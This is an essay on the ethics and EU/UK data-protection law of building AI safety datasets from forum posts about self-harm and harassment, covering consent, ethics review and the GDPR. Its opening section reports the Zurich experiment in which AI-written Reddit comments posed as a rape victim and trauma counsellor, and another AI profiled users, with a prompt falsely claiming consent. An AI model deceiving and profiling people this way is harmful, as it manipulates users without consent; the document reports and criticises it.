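Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They told neither the users nor the moderators. Some of the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A second AI system read users' posting histories and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics so that the comments could be tailored to them. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against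 Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions to that system, which falsely stated that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan the year before as one of four related studies, Ho (2025) reported in the *Washington Post*. The committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. This advice was not binding. The researchers later admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments and said disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. They had also switched from the values-based arguments the committee had considered to personalised ones without seeking new approval, according to Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're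 being persuaded by a person*.

The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April 2025. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the findings important. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the committee promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities.

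Most of the anger in this case was about deception, although critics of scraping sometimes cite the case as if it were about scraping. OpenAI had tested how persuasive its models were using a downloaded copy of the same forum, and the moderators contrasted this with experimenting on people who had not consented. One moderator said that they were happy to provide data to researchers, especially those who asked first, and that the Zurich group had crossed a line by manipulating members instead of observing them. By that standard, a team that only copies posts does not cross the line, though it may still be at fault for not asking.

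Only the profiling part of the experiment is relevant to safety datasets. Guessing a user's ethnicity from old posts requires no contact with the user, and Tan and colleagues profiled distressed users in much the same way. Nissenbaum asks whether the norms that allow someone to have a piece of information also allow them to have what they can infer from it. People who mention their exams on a forum have not thereby agreed to let a stranger profile them.

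A study of r/schizophrenia, a Reddit forum about the disorder, is a better precedent for collection alone. A British team collected posts about receiving the diagnosis, anonymised them, and published its analysis in *Current Psychology* in June 2024. The researchers had ethical approval and did not intervene in the forum. But the forum's rules clearly required moderators' approval for all research, and the team had not contacted the moderators. After complaints from members and others, the researchers apologised for the distress and retracted the paper, Retraction Watch reported.

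The forum's next steps complicate the case for individual consent. The moderators polled members, who chose to keep the existing rule, and also introduced a tag that users could display to opt out of research. Nobody used the tag, so the moderators removed it. Some members may not have noticed it, but this evidence suggests that members cared more about researchers going through the moderators than about each person being asked.

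Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, takes a similar view in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She compares moderators to the administrators of a school, whose permission researchers need before they approach the pupils. She would let researchers skip individual consent if the risk is low, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. As soon as possible afterwards, they would have to tell people what they did and let them withdraw their data. The team could meet this last condition at least partly by posting a notice on the forum before training begins.

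### The person under attack

A moderator can speak for the forum's members, but nobody on the harasser's side can speak for the woman he names. Most discussions of consent treat the sender of information as its subject. Nissenbaum distinguishes the two, which makes the target's complaint easier to see. Suppose a man posts his former partner's psychiatric diagnosis, which she told him in confidence. He broke the norm of confidentiality before any researcher found the post. A team that calls the diagnosis public is letting him decide what everyone else may do with it.

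A dataset can also make her situation worse. Every labeller who reads the post and every team that downloads it adds to the audience for her humiliation. Even if she persuades the platform to remove the post, the copies remain. Because a safety dataset gathers the worst posts and labels them by type, it can make the attack easier to find than it was among millions of ordinary messages.

There are also arguments for using abusive posts without asking the person they target. A worker who reads a threat to label it is not taking part in the abuse, and most workers will never have heard of the woman threatened. She may want others to learn from what happened to her. Asking her is also risky, because a researcher's message may show her a post she had never seen or remind her of one she had managed to forget.

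This suggests that her strongest claim is against distributing anything that identifies her, and that her claim against training is weaker. A classifier has to learn that a post attacks a private person by name, but not which person. The team could replace the name with a marker, as the GermEval organisers did with user mentions, but people who know her or who search for the post's wording may still be able to identify her from the rest of it. If they can, the team needs her agreement to publish the post.

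### Does this protect abusers?

Fuchs raises the most serious objection to this view, that a consent rule lets abusers block research on themselves. But the view does not have to give them a veto. Nissenbaum explicitly rejects the idea that privacy is simply a person's control over information. Someone who receives a threat does not owe the sender confidentiality and may show it to the police, a moderator or a researcher. A team could therefore ask people to hand over threats they have received. This would miss hatred aimed at a whole group, which has no single recipient, and over-represent people willing to revisit what was sent to them.

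A defender of consent could also exempt abusive posts and require permission only for the rest. This fits the moral intuition well but is difficult to apply, because the team cannot tell abusive posts from harmless ones until it has collected and read them all. The exemption can therefore govern what the team keeps or publishes, but not what it collects.

Deletion raises the same difficulty. The Essex rule is humane when a woman deletes a post about her overdose, but it would also let a man remove his threats from a dataset by deleting them the day after he sent them. Protecting her without helping him requires exceptions, and the researchers who want the data are poorly placed to decide when an exception applies.

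## The case for use under independent review

People who hold the third view would leave that decision to someone who does not need the data. They agree that posting publicly is not consent, but they think some research is valuable enough to do without consent. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) accepts that studying people without informed consent may be justifiable when the public interest is at stake, and calls for a research ethics committee to examine the justification wherever one is available. It also lists measures short of individual consent, such as asking a community as a whole or posting a public notice.

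### A test in four steps

A reviewer needs some way to tell a justified use from an unjustified one. European courts apply a proportionality test when a government restricts a right, and the same test works for a safety dataset:

1. The team has a real aim, and can say who will use the classifier and for what.
2. Using these posts would serve that aim.
3. No less intrusive method would serve it about as well.
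4. The expected gain outweighs the harm to the people in the data.

The weighing of harms against benefits comes last, so a large benefit cannot excuse a use that fails an earlier step, as it could in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If 2,000 posts would train the classifier as well as 10,000, the team is not allowed to take the other 8,000, however many people the classifier would help.

In 2021 the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), an academic network backed by an industry-funded forum, published Sold and Junk's *Researching Extremist Content on Social Media Platforms*, which applies much the same test. Sold and Junk accept that research in general may count as a legitimate purpose, so the first step will stop few projects. Most of the screening happens at the third step, where they want researchers to explain in detail why they need personal data and whether less data,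 or another kind, would do. Researchers whose plan fails at this step should change it before anyone weighs its benefits.

### How researchers study extremists without asking

Extremism researchers have argued about consent for years, and their subjects resemble the people who write harassing posts. Many researchers work covertly, reading and collecting posts without telling the people who wrote them. In *Lurking with the Radical Right*, Vaughan describes the usual justifications: asking thousands of people is impractical, the forums are open to anyone, and asking for consent makes the researcher visible to a hostile community that may respond with organised mass harassment.

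Vaughan doubts the claim that the forums are public. One far-right site warns users that their posts may become news, but others do not. Vaughan also cautions against scraping first just because it is easy. The safeguards in Vaughan's own covert study of Reddit and YouTube include ethics approval, a data management plan and paraphrasing.

Sold and Junk add that people who know a researcher is watching may change what they write or move to another channel. This is a good reason for secrecy during a study of live conversation, but it does not apply to a team that wants old posts, because asking permission cannot change what someone has already written.

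Hacked data is a harder case, because the people in it never chose to make all of it public. *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (Ienca and Vayena, 2021) treats such research as ethically problematic by default but allows exceptions that meet six requirements. A presentation from the review board at SUNY Downstate (2024) lists them as benefits that outweigh the risks, attention to consent, protection of privacy, data unavailable from conventional sources, a clear record of where the data came from, and approval by a trained ethics body.

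In *Ethical Conundrums*, Waldek, Ballsun-Stanton and colleagues (2025) describe taking a project through these requirements at Victoria University in Australia. The project looks for online behaviour that precedes far-right violence. It uses the database of Iron March, a neo-fascist discussion board whose contents appeared online in 2019, and more than 40 million posts, some of them private, from a 2021 breach of the social network Gab.

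They argue that no other source would meet their needs. Iron March's users wrote with little thought of being watched, and Gab now blocks scraping. For contrast, they cite two researchers who wanted to use hacked data from the funding site Patreon but decided against it because they did not need it.

Waldek and colleagues argued that seeking consent would do more harm than going without it. They would first have had to identify the person behind each pseudonym, which is itself an intrusion and, in their view, a breach of Australian privacy law. People who had since left the movement might feel shame or fear, or be drawn back in. Others might welcome the attention, a risk for the researchers, who belong to groups that the far right attacks. They promised to replace usernames, study patterns rather than individuals, and avoid quotation. The committee waived the consent requirement. Waldek and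 colleagues concede that someone could still expose a user as a far-right extremist.

The applicants wrote this account themselves, so it is better evidence of which arguments succeeded than of how hard the committee tested them. One of those arguments was that the Iron March data is valuable because users believed nobody was watching, but that belief also makes reading the data more intrusive. The same is true of a self-harm forum, where posts are useful because members write frankly to each other.

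### Applying the test to the two sets of posts

The team in the running example would probably pass the first step for both sets, but a reviewer should ask what happens after the classifier flags a message. The tool serves people in distress if the flag leads a chatbot to give them a better answer, but it may not if the flag leads a platform to delete their posts.

The self-harm posts need a careful check at the second step, because a classifier meant for a chatbot will have to read messages that differ from forum posts. Tan and colleagues describe a typical forum post as two to four paragraphs long and an opening message to a support chatbot as brief and possibly guarded. They checked a sample of their machine-rewritten posts by hand and found that about 10% did not preserve the severity of the original. Real posts still contain slang that a developer would not think of, so they probably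 serve the aim, but the team should show this on a small sample before it collects 10,000.

The arguments from extremism research mostly fail at the third step. Nobody on a self-harm forum is likely to threaten a researcher who asks for consent, and the moderators are easy to find. One good reason remains for not writing to each poster. *What Parents Can See* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about young people and AI companions, explains that asking would have meant contacting people, many of them minors, about sensitive disclosures. This is a reason not to send thousands of private messages, but it does not excuse a team that never approached the moderators or posted a notice.

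The fourth step is more favourable to the project. Sold and Junk ask researchers to make sure that vulnerable groups do not bear the burdens of work that benefits others, and here the people at risk resemble those who could benefit. A reviewer could reasonably approve training once the moderators had agreed. Open publication is harder to defend, because training the classifier does not require it. *Harmful Suicide Content Detection* (2024) describes a more restricted way to let others check the work. Its developers obtained board approval before they collected any data, and they will share the benchmark only with researchers who have their own approval.

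The third step works differently for the harassing posts. Asking the harassers for consent is dangerous and most would refuse, so the case for a waiver is close to the one Waldek and colleagues made. But the team has to show that it needs each part of a post, which would justify using the wording of a threat but not the name of the woman threatened. A reviewer should also ask whether people who have received threats could supply enough examples.

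At the fourth step, the harasser's interests weigh fairly little, provided nobody can trace him through the dataset, and the target's weigh much more. She has already suffered the abuse, and she would now bear a further risk for a tool that will mostly protect other people. Waldek and colleagues weighed risks to users, platforms and researchers, so their reasoning is of little help in weighing her interests. Training on masked posts could pass without anyone's consent, but publishing a post from which someone could recognise her should fail unless she agrees.

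A reviewer might therefore approve the harassing posts for training sooner than the self-harm posts, although the harassing posts are far nastier to read. The team can consult the forum but has no comparable way to consult the harassers.

### What a reviewer can do that a rule cannot

A rule such as the Common Rule's exemption for public information applies equally to every open forum, whereas a review committee can approve training but refuse publication, or ask for a smaller sample. The committee can also ask people who have harmed themselves or lived through harassment what they think of the plan. Someone who once used a self-harm forum may know that a particular detail would identify a member to other members, or that people would stop posting if they heard of the project.

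The retracted study of r/schizophrenia had ethics approval, but this advice came late. The researchers withdrew the study after discussions that included people with lived experience, according to Retraction Watch. A moderator explained that speaking even semi-anonymously is hard for someone who struggles with paranoia, which made the intrusion worse. The committee could have learned this by asking beforehand. A University of Zurich spokesperson told 404 Media that the university's ethics committee intended to coordinate with online communities in future.

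Ten people with mental-health training reviewed Tan and colleagues' categories and warned against treating refusal or referral as the right response to every message. Their advice improved the benchmark, but it did not show how the people who wrote the forum posts would feel about being included in it.

Few committees have members with this kind of knowledge. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022) recommends including people the research will affect. The report draws on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions. It cites SAIL, a databank whose reviewers include lay members and ask whether a project serves the public good.

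### Objections from researchers

Researchers who would use public posts without asking complain that review boards do not understand the technology, and board staff partly agree. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which staff at 59 American boards reported lacking technical expertise and disagreed about which studies of online behaviour need review. A board without that expertise may accept a promise to remove usernames without realising that anyone can search for the remaining text.

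Two studies from September 2026 show how much the outcome of review can vary. *What Parents Can See* received approval. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* used similar Reddit material on teenagers and companion chatbots, including disclosures of self-harm by possible minors, but reviewers determined that it was not human subjects research. The second team still treated its corpus as sensitive, left out usernames and paraphrased quotations, apparently with little prompting from the board.

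The complaint about delay also has some support. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites cases in which researchers abandoned projects because review took too long, and notes that committee members are often unpaid volunteers. If a classifier needs fresh examples whenever slang changes, a full review each time would harm the people it protects. A board could avoid most of this delay by approving a programme of updates under fixed conditions and reviewing it again only if the source or purpose changes. Expertise is also easier to obtain than the complaint suggests. Waldek and colleagues credit part of their success to the committee's chair, who advised them before they applied.

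### Objections from defenders of consent

Someone who thinks the team must ask the people who wrote the posts will point out that those people never appointed the committee to decide for them. Supporters of independent review have no full answer to this. They can only offer a decision-maker with less to gain than the researchers, which helps only if the decision is binding, and in Zurich it was not. A committee that reviews a plan once, in advance, can also miss what the researchers later do. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that the AI's pose as a trauma therapist would probably have ruled out calling the study low-risk, but that she might not have foreseen that pose.

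Review is also least common where consent is missing. Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021), in *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, found that fewer than 0.8% of language-processing papers since 2006 had sought review board approval. Of the 58 such papers they examined closely, 24 had sought it for collecting data, often directly from people, but only seven for scraping and one for reusing an existing dataset. Those figures are old, and many papers in the field involve no personal data. But the same pattern appears in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of chatbots and suicidal ideation. Its ethics statement reports board approval for a survey of consenting participants but mentions none for the Reddit posts, which were used without their writers' consent.

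The largest gap in independent review is at companies. Santy and colleagues found a mention of ethics review in only one of 841 industry papers. Some large companies have internal committees. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that these can have more staff and a wider remit than university boards, and that at least one reviews projects again as they develop. But none of the committees it spoke to had lay members or outside experts, and some committees can only make recommendations. Companies also often make the outsiders they consult sign non-disclosure agreements.

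Almost any product can claim a safety purpose. The Decoder reported that the Zurich researchers defended their secret experiment as a way to help understand and resist AI manipulation. A company could also claim a safety purpose for a tool that detects distress in order to keep lonely users talking. The claim should therefore not count until the company has named the harm, the people it will protect and what the tool will do when it finds them. An outsider must also be able to check those answers and reject the plan. Under this view, a company that shows its plan only to its own employees may not go without consent.

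## The legal basis for processing posts under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, an organisation decides for itself whether it may use people's posts without their consent. It does not usually need outside approval in advance, but it must be able to justify the decision if a regulator asks. It is only partly settled how regulators would judge a safety dataset. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators sit, published two relevant drafts for consultation in 2026, one on scientific research in April and one on scraping in July.

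### Who answers for a scraped post

The GDPR covers posts even when anyone can read them. It applies as soon as someone collects, stores or labels text about an identifiable person, including someone who can be identified only by combining the text with other information. If a man harasses a woman by name in a post, the post is her personal data and often his as well, so a team that uses it may owe duties to both of them.

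Those duties fall on the controller, the person or body that decides why and how to process the data. The scraping draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), explains who the controller is when several organisations take part. If a developer hires a firm to scrape posts and tells it which sources and kinds of data to collect, the developer is generally the controller. The firm is a processor, which acts on the developer's behalf. Two organisations that choose the collection criteria together are joint controllers, even if one does all the scraping and the other all the training. If a developer obtains a dataset that another organisation or person already scraped, the developer and the scraper are in principle each responsible for their own use of the data.

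In the running example, the university or company that employs the team is the controller for everything from the first download to publication. Anyone who then downloads the dataset becomes the controller of a new copy and needs a separate legal basis. Assuming that the previous publisher had removed whatever identified people, as Tan and colleagues did with earlier datasets, would be risky. The law firm Sidley suggests in *What Do the European Data Protection Board's Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* that buyers check how a dataset was made. Regulators can also act against companies that only use a finished model if they fail to assess whether its developer processed personal data unlawfully, according to Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* (2026).

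A woman who wants her post removed can therefore ask each controller separately, but after open publication she and the team might not know who all the controllers are.

### Consent and its alternatives

A private team would normally rely on legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent under three conditions. A public university cannot use this ground for its public tasks. It needs a law that gives it a research task in the public interest. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) list examples of such laws from Finland, France and Sweden. Private bodies can use such a law too if it covers their work.

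The EDPB thinks consent will rarely work as a legal basis for scraping, because a scraper has no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot identify them all beforehand. Posting openly is not consent to scraping for a particular purpose, and neither is the lack of a robots.txt file on the site. The Apertus developers assumed they had permission to scrape sites without that file, but such permission is not consent under the GDPR.

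Some members of the self-harm forum might be unable to give valid consent, even if the team could write to all of them. The EDPB tells researchers not to rely on consent from people whose mental or physical condition severely affects their capacity to give it, though being a patient does not by itself rule out consent. In one of its examples, an institute studying people with a neurological disease asks a patients' organisation who could consent, and leaves out those who could not. Doing the same on the forum might exclude the posts written in the deepest crisis, which are the most important for a classifier to recognise.

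### The three conditions

A legitimate interest must be lawful, precisely stated, and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's examples include developing a chatbot to assist users and detecting fraudulent content or behaviour. A classifier for threats and self-harm is similar to the fraud example, so the team should meet this requirement if it can say which service will use the classifier and what that service will do with the output.

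The necessity test requires that the posts serve the legitimate interest and that no less intrusive method would work equally well. In its scraping draft, the EDPB tells developers to consider synthetic data before they collect any personal data, and afterwards to replace some or all of the real data with synthetic data where feasible. Real posts can still pass this test if synthetic ones train a worse classifier, because the substitute is then not equally effective. But the team must have looked into this, and a small trial with invented posts would be much better evidence than an assertion that real ones are more authentic. The EDPB also asks for narrow collection criteria and filters that remove strings such as phone numbers. A team that takes 10,000 posts from one forum is better placed to meet these requirements than a developer who crawls the whole web.

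Other parts of the advice fit safety datasets badly. The EDPB wants developers to exclude sites used mainly by minors, and it suggests excluding sites on especially sensitive subjects and material that could expose people to abuse or physical harm. This makes sense for a developer who wants a lot of ordinary text and collects sensitive posts by accident, but the team is looking for sensitive posts. Read strictly, the advice could rule out both halves of its dataset. The EDPB also says that controllers should choose measures case by case, so the advice more plausibly means that a team that cannot exclude sensitive material must do more to protect the people in it.

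Finally, the interests and rights of the people in the data must not override the team's interest. Those interests and rights carry more weight when the data is more sensitive. The EDPB also considers the chance that people will censor themselves if they feel watched, as members of a support forum might.

Much depends on how people could reasonably expect their data to be used. The EDPB thinks people are generally more likely to expect others to use data that they themselves have made visible to everyone. For example, users can expect developers to scrape their content for AI if the platform is open, doesn't prohibit scraping and tells them it may happen, but not if it blocks scrapers and says it doesn't allow AI developers to use their data. The forum in the running example probably falls between these cases, since it is open but may never have told its members about scraping. A notice from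 the team would help, but the EDPB says that informing people about a use of their data is not enough by itself to make them expect it.

The target of a harassing post has a stronger argument. She did not make anything visible, so the team cannot rely on the rule of thumb against her.

### How safeguards can tip the balance

If the balance goes against the team, the team can add safeguards and weigh the interests again. The added safeguards must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so keeping the posts secure or answering requests from the people in them does not count.

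In one EDPB example, a company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and does nothing to protect them or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. In another, the balance "may generally be considered as met" if the developer of a text generator uses only text that people have manifestly made public and that copyright holders have not withheld. The developer must also limit what the model can repeat, restrict harmful output, name its sources and make it easy for people to exercise their rights.

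For the self-harm posts, the team could replace usernames with placeholders, leave out sections meant for teenagers, let members opt out before collection, and delete the raw posts early. Training might then pass the balancing test, though posts about self-harm are health data and need a further exception. For the harassing posts, the most important safeguard is removing the target's name and other identifying details. Publishing either set openly would weaken nearly every other safeguard.

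### How far the scraping draft reaches

The draft covers private organisations that scrape outside sources to train generative AI. It does not cover public universities, or platforms that train on posts they already hold, though the GDPR applies to both. The draft is also not final, and the EDPB took comments on it from 8 July to 30 October 2026. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes major changes as unlikely.

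A plain classifier returns a label and creates no new content, so it seems to fall outside the draft. It is less clear whether guard models do. Llama Guard, for example, is a generative language model that Meta fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe, and the draft covers fine-tuning existing generative models.

This makes little difference to the main legal test, because its three conditions come from the GDPR itself and the EDPB (2024) had already discussed them in an opinion on AI models in general. It does change the weight of some risks. The draft partly covers models that repeat personal data or generate deepfakes, which a classifier that outputs only a score does not do in ordinary use. CIPL (2025), an industry-backed policy centre, says the legal analysis and safeguards differ substantially between narrow and general-purpose models. That is reasonable for the finished model, but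 the risks of collecting, labelling and publishing 20,000 posts are the same whatever the team trains on them.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) criticises the draft for admitting technical limits but not always adjusting its demands to them. The EDPB accepts, for instance, that a controller may not know exactly what it has scraped and that a model cannot easily unlearn it. The team would have trouble relying on the first limit, because its workers read every post to label it.

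### When safety work counts as research

The GDPR's rules are looser for scientific research than for other processing, whether a university or a company does it. The EDPB's research draft lists six factors for deciding what qualifies. Researchers can presume that a project qualifies if it meets all six. Otherwise, they have to explain why it should still count.

One of the draft's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI together with a university, and it qualifies. The table compares it with a hypothetical company that trains a safety filter on scraped posts and publishes nothing.

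| Factor | Start-up's study of bias | Company's unpublished safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical approach | The funder requires established scientific methods | Likely, if engineers test the filter systematically |
| Ethical standards | A university ethics board reviews the project | Hard to show without a review |
| Verifiable and shared results | A peer-reviewed paper | Absent |
| Independent, qualified researchers | Researchers choose their methods and work with a university | Doubtful if managers set the questions and control what comes out |
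| Aim of adding to general knowledge and wellbeing | Other researchers benefit, and the company may also profit | Partly met, since users may be safer but nobody else learns how |
| Potential to advance knowledge | Not discussed separately, but likely | Possible, but outsiders cannot tell |

The safety filter probably does not qualify as scientific research in its current form, though it has a stronger case than the draft's example of a project that fails, in which a retailer studies its customers' purchases to plan its marketing. The company could improve its case by submitting its plan to an ethics board and publishing its methods and error rates. The EDPB accepts that trade secrets can limit what a company shares, and that results may come out later. The company would not have to publish the posts themselves. The EDPB considers it normally appropriate to publish directly identifiable data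 only in certain fields, such as research on politicians, or with the person's consent.

Research status makes it easier to reuse data. The GDPR normally requires a new use to be compatible with the purpose for which the data were collected, but it presumes that research is compatible. If the forum's operator gave the team its posts for a study, neither would have to show that the study was compatible with the operator's original purpose, but both would still need a legal basis. In the draft's example closest to a safety dataset, a private institute scrapes social media to study a dialect, then uses the posts to build a spelling app for a second study. The EDPB accepts this reuse once the legal basis has been reassessed.

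Under the GDPR, reusing personal data for scientific research is presumed compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected, provided appropriate safeguards are in place. The presumption doesn't cover reusing research data for other purposes. If a team collects posts for research and later wants to use them in a commercial moderation service, it has to show that the new purpose is compatible.

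The EDPB also says that controllers can often give research "significant weight" in the balancing test, because genuine research benefits society. They must still consider what people expect, perhaps by consulting an organisation that represents them, and weigh any risks that remain after safeguards. For the forum, they could consult a self-harm charity as well as the moderators.

A safety aim and research funding do not guarantee that regulators will accept a project. The city council of Trento in Italy took part in two EU-funded projects, MARVEL and PROTECTOR. According to Caso (2024), the projects were meant to detect dangers to public safety, including around places of worship. Statewatch's *Italy* reports that PROTECTOR provided for collecting hateful messages from social media alongside surveillance footage. The Italian regulator declared the council's processing unlawful on 11 January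 2024 (Caso, 2024) and fined the council €50,000, or half that if it paid within 30 days. The council also had to stop the processing and delete the data, including content from Twitter and YouTube (Comune di Trento, 2025). Because the projects also used street cameras and microphones, the case is weaker evidence of what would happen to a project that collected only posts.

### Telling people about it

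Under Article 14 of the GDPR, a controller that gets someone's personal data from another source must tell that person the purpose and legal basis of the processing, the source of the data and what rights they have. The controller is exempt if telling them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To decide whether the effort is disproportionate, the EDPB weighs it against the effect on people of not being told, considering how many people are involved, how old the data are and what safeguards are in place.

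The scraping draft gives two examples of how a developer must inform people that it is using their posts. In the first, a developer collects a huge volume of social media and forum posts going back 20 years, with no direct identifiers. A public notice is enough because the developer has no practical way to contact thousands or millions of people. In the second, a developer fine-tunes a language model on two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people. It must inform each of them because the data includes their full names and email addresses.

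The self-harm forum lies between these examples. Its members use nicknames, but the team could probably reach many of them through the forum's message system, and the second example suggests that a few thousand people are not too many to contact. It is therefore far from certain that the exception applies if the posts are recent. If they are more than ten years old, the team has a stronger case, because the research draft lists a dataset's age as a possible reason not to contact people individually. The EDPB warns controllers outside research not to use the exception routinely.

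Where it does apply, Utrecht University advises its researchers to post a message on the platform with a link to a privacy statement. It also suggests that researchers who delay notice could hold a question-and-answer session there. The EDPB requires a public notice in any case, and calls it good practice to include a searchable list of the web addresses scraped. Including that list would be a mistake for a self-harm forum, because it would lead readers straight to the posts. Naming the forum and the collection dates would be enough for members to recognise that the notice concerns them.

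A research team could argue that it need not inform people who send threats, but only if their objections would seriously damage the project. The research draft describes a similar case, in which researchers study reports of suspected child abuse without informing the suspected parents, who would inevitably object and ruin the study. The researchers compensate with ethical approval, pseudonymised data, secure storage and limited retention.

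That argument does not apply to the woman named in a threat, and her name may make her easy to find. If the team masks names during collection, it may be unable to tell her that it is processing her data, but the GDPR does not require it to keep her name solely to contact her. The team should mask names to protect her, not to avoid its duty to inform her. In a related setting, the EDPB warns researchers that knowingly deleting contact details and then failing to inform people may break the law.

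### Erasure and objection

If the team relies on legitimate interest to use someone's post, that person can object for reasons arising from their own situation. The team must then stop using the post unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If it has to stop, it must normally also erase the post on request.

Researchers can refuse erasure only if it would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The EDPB reads this exception narrowly. In its example of a justified refusal, a developer asks an institute to remove an entry bearing his former first name from a history of open-source software. The institute can refuse because the study depends on an accurate record of who did what. Removing one post from 10,000 would rarely damage the research that much, so a woman who asks the team to delete her post about an overdose should usually succeed.

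Researchers can also reject an objection if they need the data for a task in the public interest. The EDPB extends this to private bodies whose legitimate interest coincides with a public one, but they still have to consider the objector's circumstances. National law may limit these rights further.

A harasser has the same rights. If he objects, the team could reply that protecting his targets is a compelling ground for keeping his post, but it would have to explain why it needs that particular post when it has thousands of others. If hundreds of harassers objected in a coordinated campaign, the team would probably find it easier to refuse, because losing all their posts could spoil the classifier.

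These rights can be hard to use. If the team can no longer tell which post a woman wrote, it need not act on her erasure request until she supplies something that identifies the post, such as its text. Erasing the post also doesn't change a model already trained on it, as with the asbestos tweet. Objections are therefore most useful before training. In the scraping draft, the EDPB suggests an opt-out list that people can join even before their posts are collected, which would also count as a safeguard in the balancing test.

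### The United Kingdom

The UK has its own version of the GDPR, which Parliament amended in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A new ground, "recognised legitimate interest", came into force on 5 February 2026, and the UK regulator, the ICO, published final guidance on it in March, according to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026). Processing on this ground must be necessary, but no balancing test is required. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Schedule 4* (2025) lists safeguarding children or adults at risk as a qualifying purpose, and this includes protecting a "type of individual" as well as a particular person. A developer could argue that a self-harm classifier does this, but the argument is doubtful. The ICO's *Safeguarding condition* says the processing must be targeted, proportionate and "more than just useful", and its example is a charity that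 reports one neglected child, which is very different from training a classifier on thousands of strangers' posts. People could also still object. The Act's research provisions are more promising. *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Part 5* (2025) covers any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", commercial or not. It treats reuse for research as compatible with the original purpose if the required safeguards are in place and the controller did not originally collect the data by consent. The definition does not expressly require publication, so the company with the unpublished safety filter has a better chance of qualifying in the UK than under the EDPB's six factors. It would still need a legal basis, because under the Act compatibility alone does not make processing lawful.

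## Health, belief and offence data under the GDPR

Most of the posts a safety team wants contain special category data, which Article 9 of the GDPR forbids anyone to process unless one of ten exceptions applies. Neither a legitimate interest nor a good purpose is among them, so the team needs an exception as well as the usual lawful basis for processing. Meeting an exception is harder for the team than for an ordinary scraper, because the team looks for sensitive data on purpose.

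### Which posts are sensitive

A post in which a woman describes cutting herself is health data, which covers mental as well as physical health. A harassing post may reveal the politics of the man who wrote it, and the religion, ethnicity or sexuality of the woman he attacks. A tweet that insults Muslims in general reveals nothing about any particular Muslim, though it may reveal something about its author's beliefs.

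The EU's Court of Justice reads these categories broadly. In a 2022 Lithuanian case (C-184/20), it held that publishing the name of an official's partner involves sensitive data, because readers can infer the official's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook's collection of data from other websites, it held that Article 9 applies even if the information is incorrect or the company was not trying to obtain it. If a harasser mistakenly calls a woman a Muslim because of her surname, the post can still be sensitive data about her.

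Under the same judgment, if someone collects data in bulk and cannot separate the sensitive items at that moment, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition. This rule applies to a team building an abuse dataset, which has to download all the posts before it can sort them, even if most are harmless.

Article 9 protects only people who can be identified. Usernames and links to profiles usually arrive with the text, so a team needs an exception for the collection itself, even if it removes all identifying details an hour later.

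### The search-engine case

Developers who crawl the whole web face a similar problem, since nobody can copy billions of pages without copying information about someone's illness. The EDPB's draft on scraping offers them limited relief, based on the Court's 2019 judgment in *GC and Others* (C-136/17).

Four people had asked Google to remove certain links from the results of searches for their names. One link concerned a man's former role in the Church of Scientology, and another concerned a man's conviction for sexually assaulting children. If Article 9 applied to search engines as it does to everyone else, Google would have needed an exception for each such page before indexing it. The Court refused to exempt search engines, but held that the prohibition applies to them only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, Google has to check a link when the person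 concerned complains about it.

The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI training, case by case, if four conditions hold:

1. The scraping is similar in relevant ways to what a search engine does.
2. The developer processes sensitive data only incidentally and residually, and never on purpose.
3. It is difficult or impossible to tell whether the material contains sensitive data, and how much, and so to avoid collecting it.
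4. The developer does what is within its power to stop sensitive data from spreading.

The fourth condition requires the developer to filter out sensitive data before collection, exclude sites that are full of it, delete any that gets through as soon as someone identifies it, make the model resistant to attempts to extract it, and monitor what the finished system produces.

The self-harm half of the running example fails the second condition. The EDPB defines incidental collection as unintended collection that happens to some extent despite measures to prevent it, and the team chose this forum because its members write about hurting themselves. This half of the example fails the third condition for the same reason. The first is also doubtful, because a search engine sends people to a page that its owner can still change or delete, whereas a dataset is a separate copy. To meet the fourth,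 the team would have to delete each sensitive post on identifying it, and because its labellers identify all of them, it would have none left to train on.

The team has a slightly better argument about the harassing posts, because if it searches for threats against private individuals, any mention of a target's religion may be incidental. But many hate speech datasets, such as HateXplain, label posts by the group they target. A team that does this, or that searches for slurs against Jews or gay men, cannot call the information incidental.

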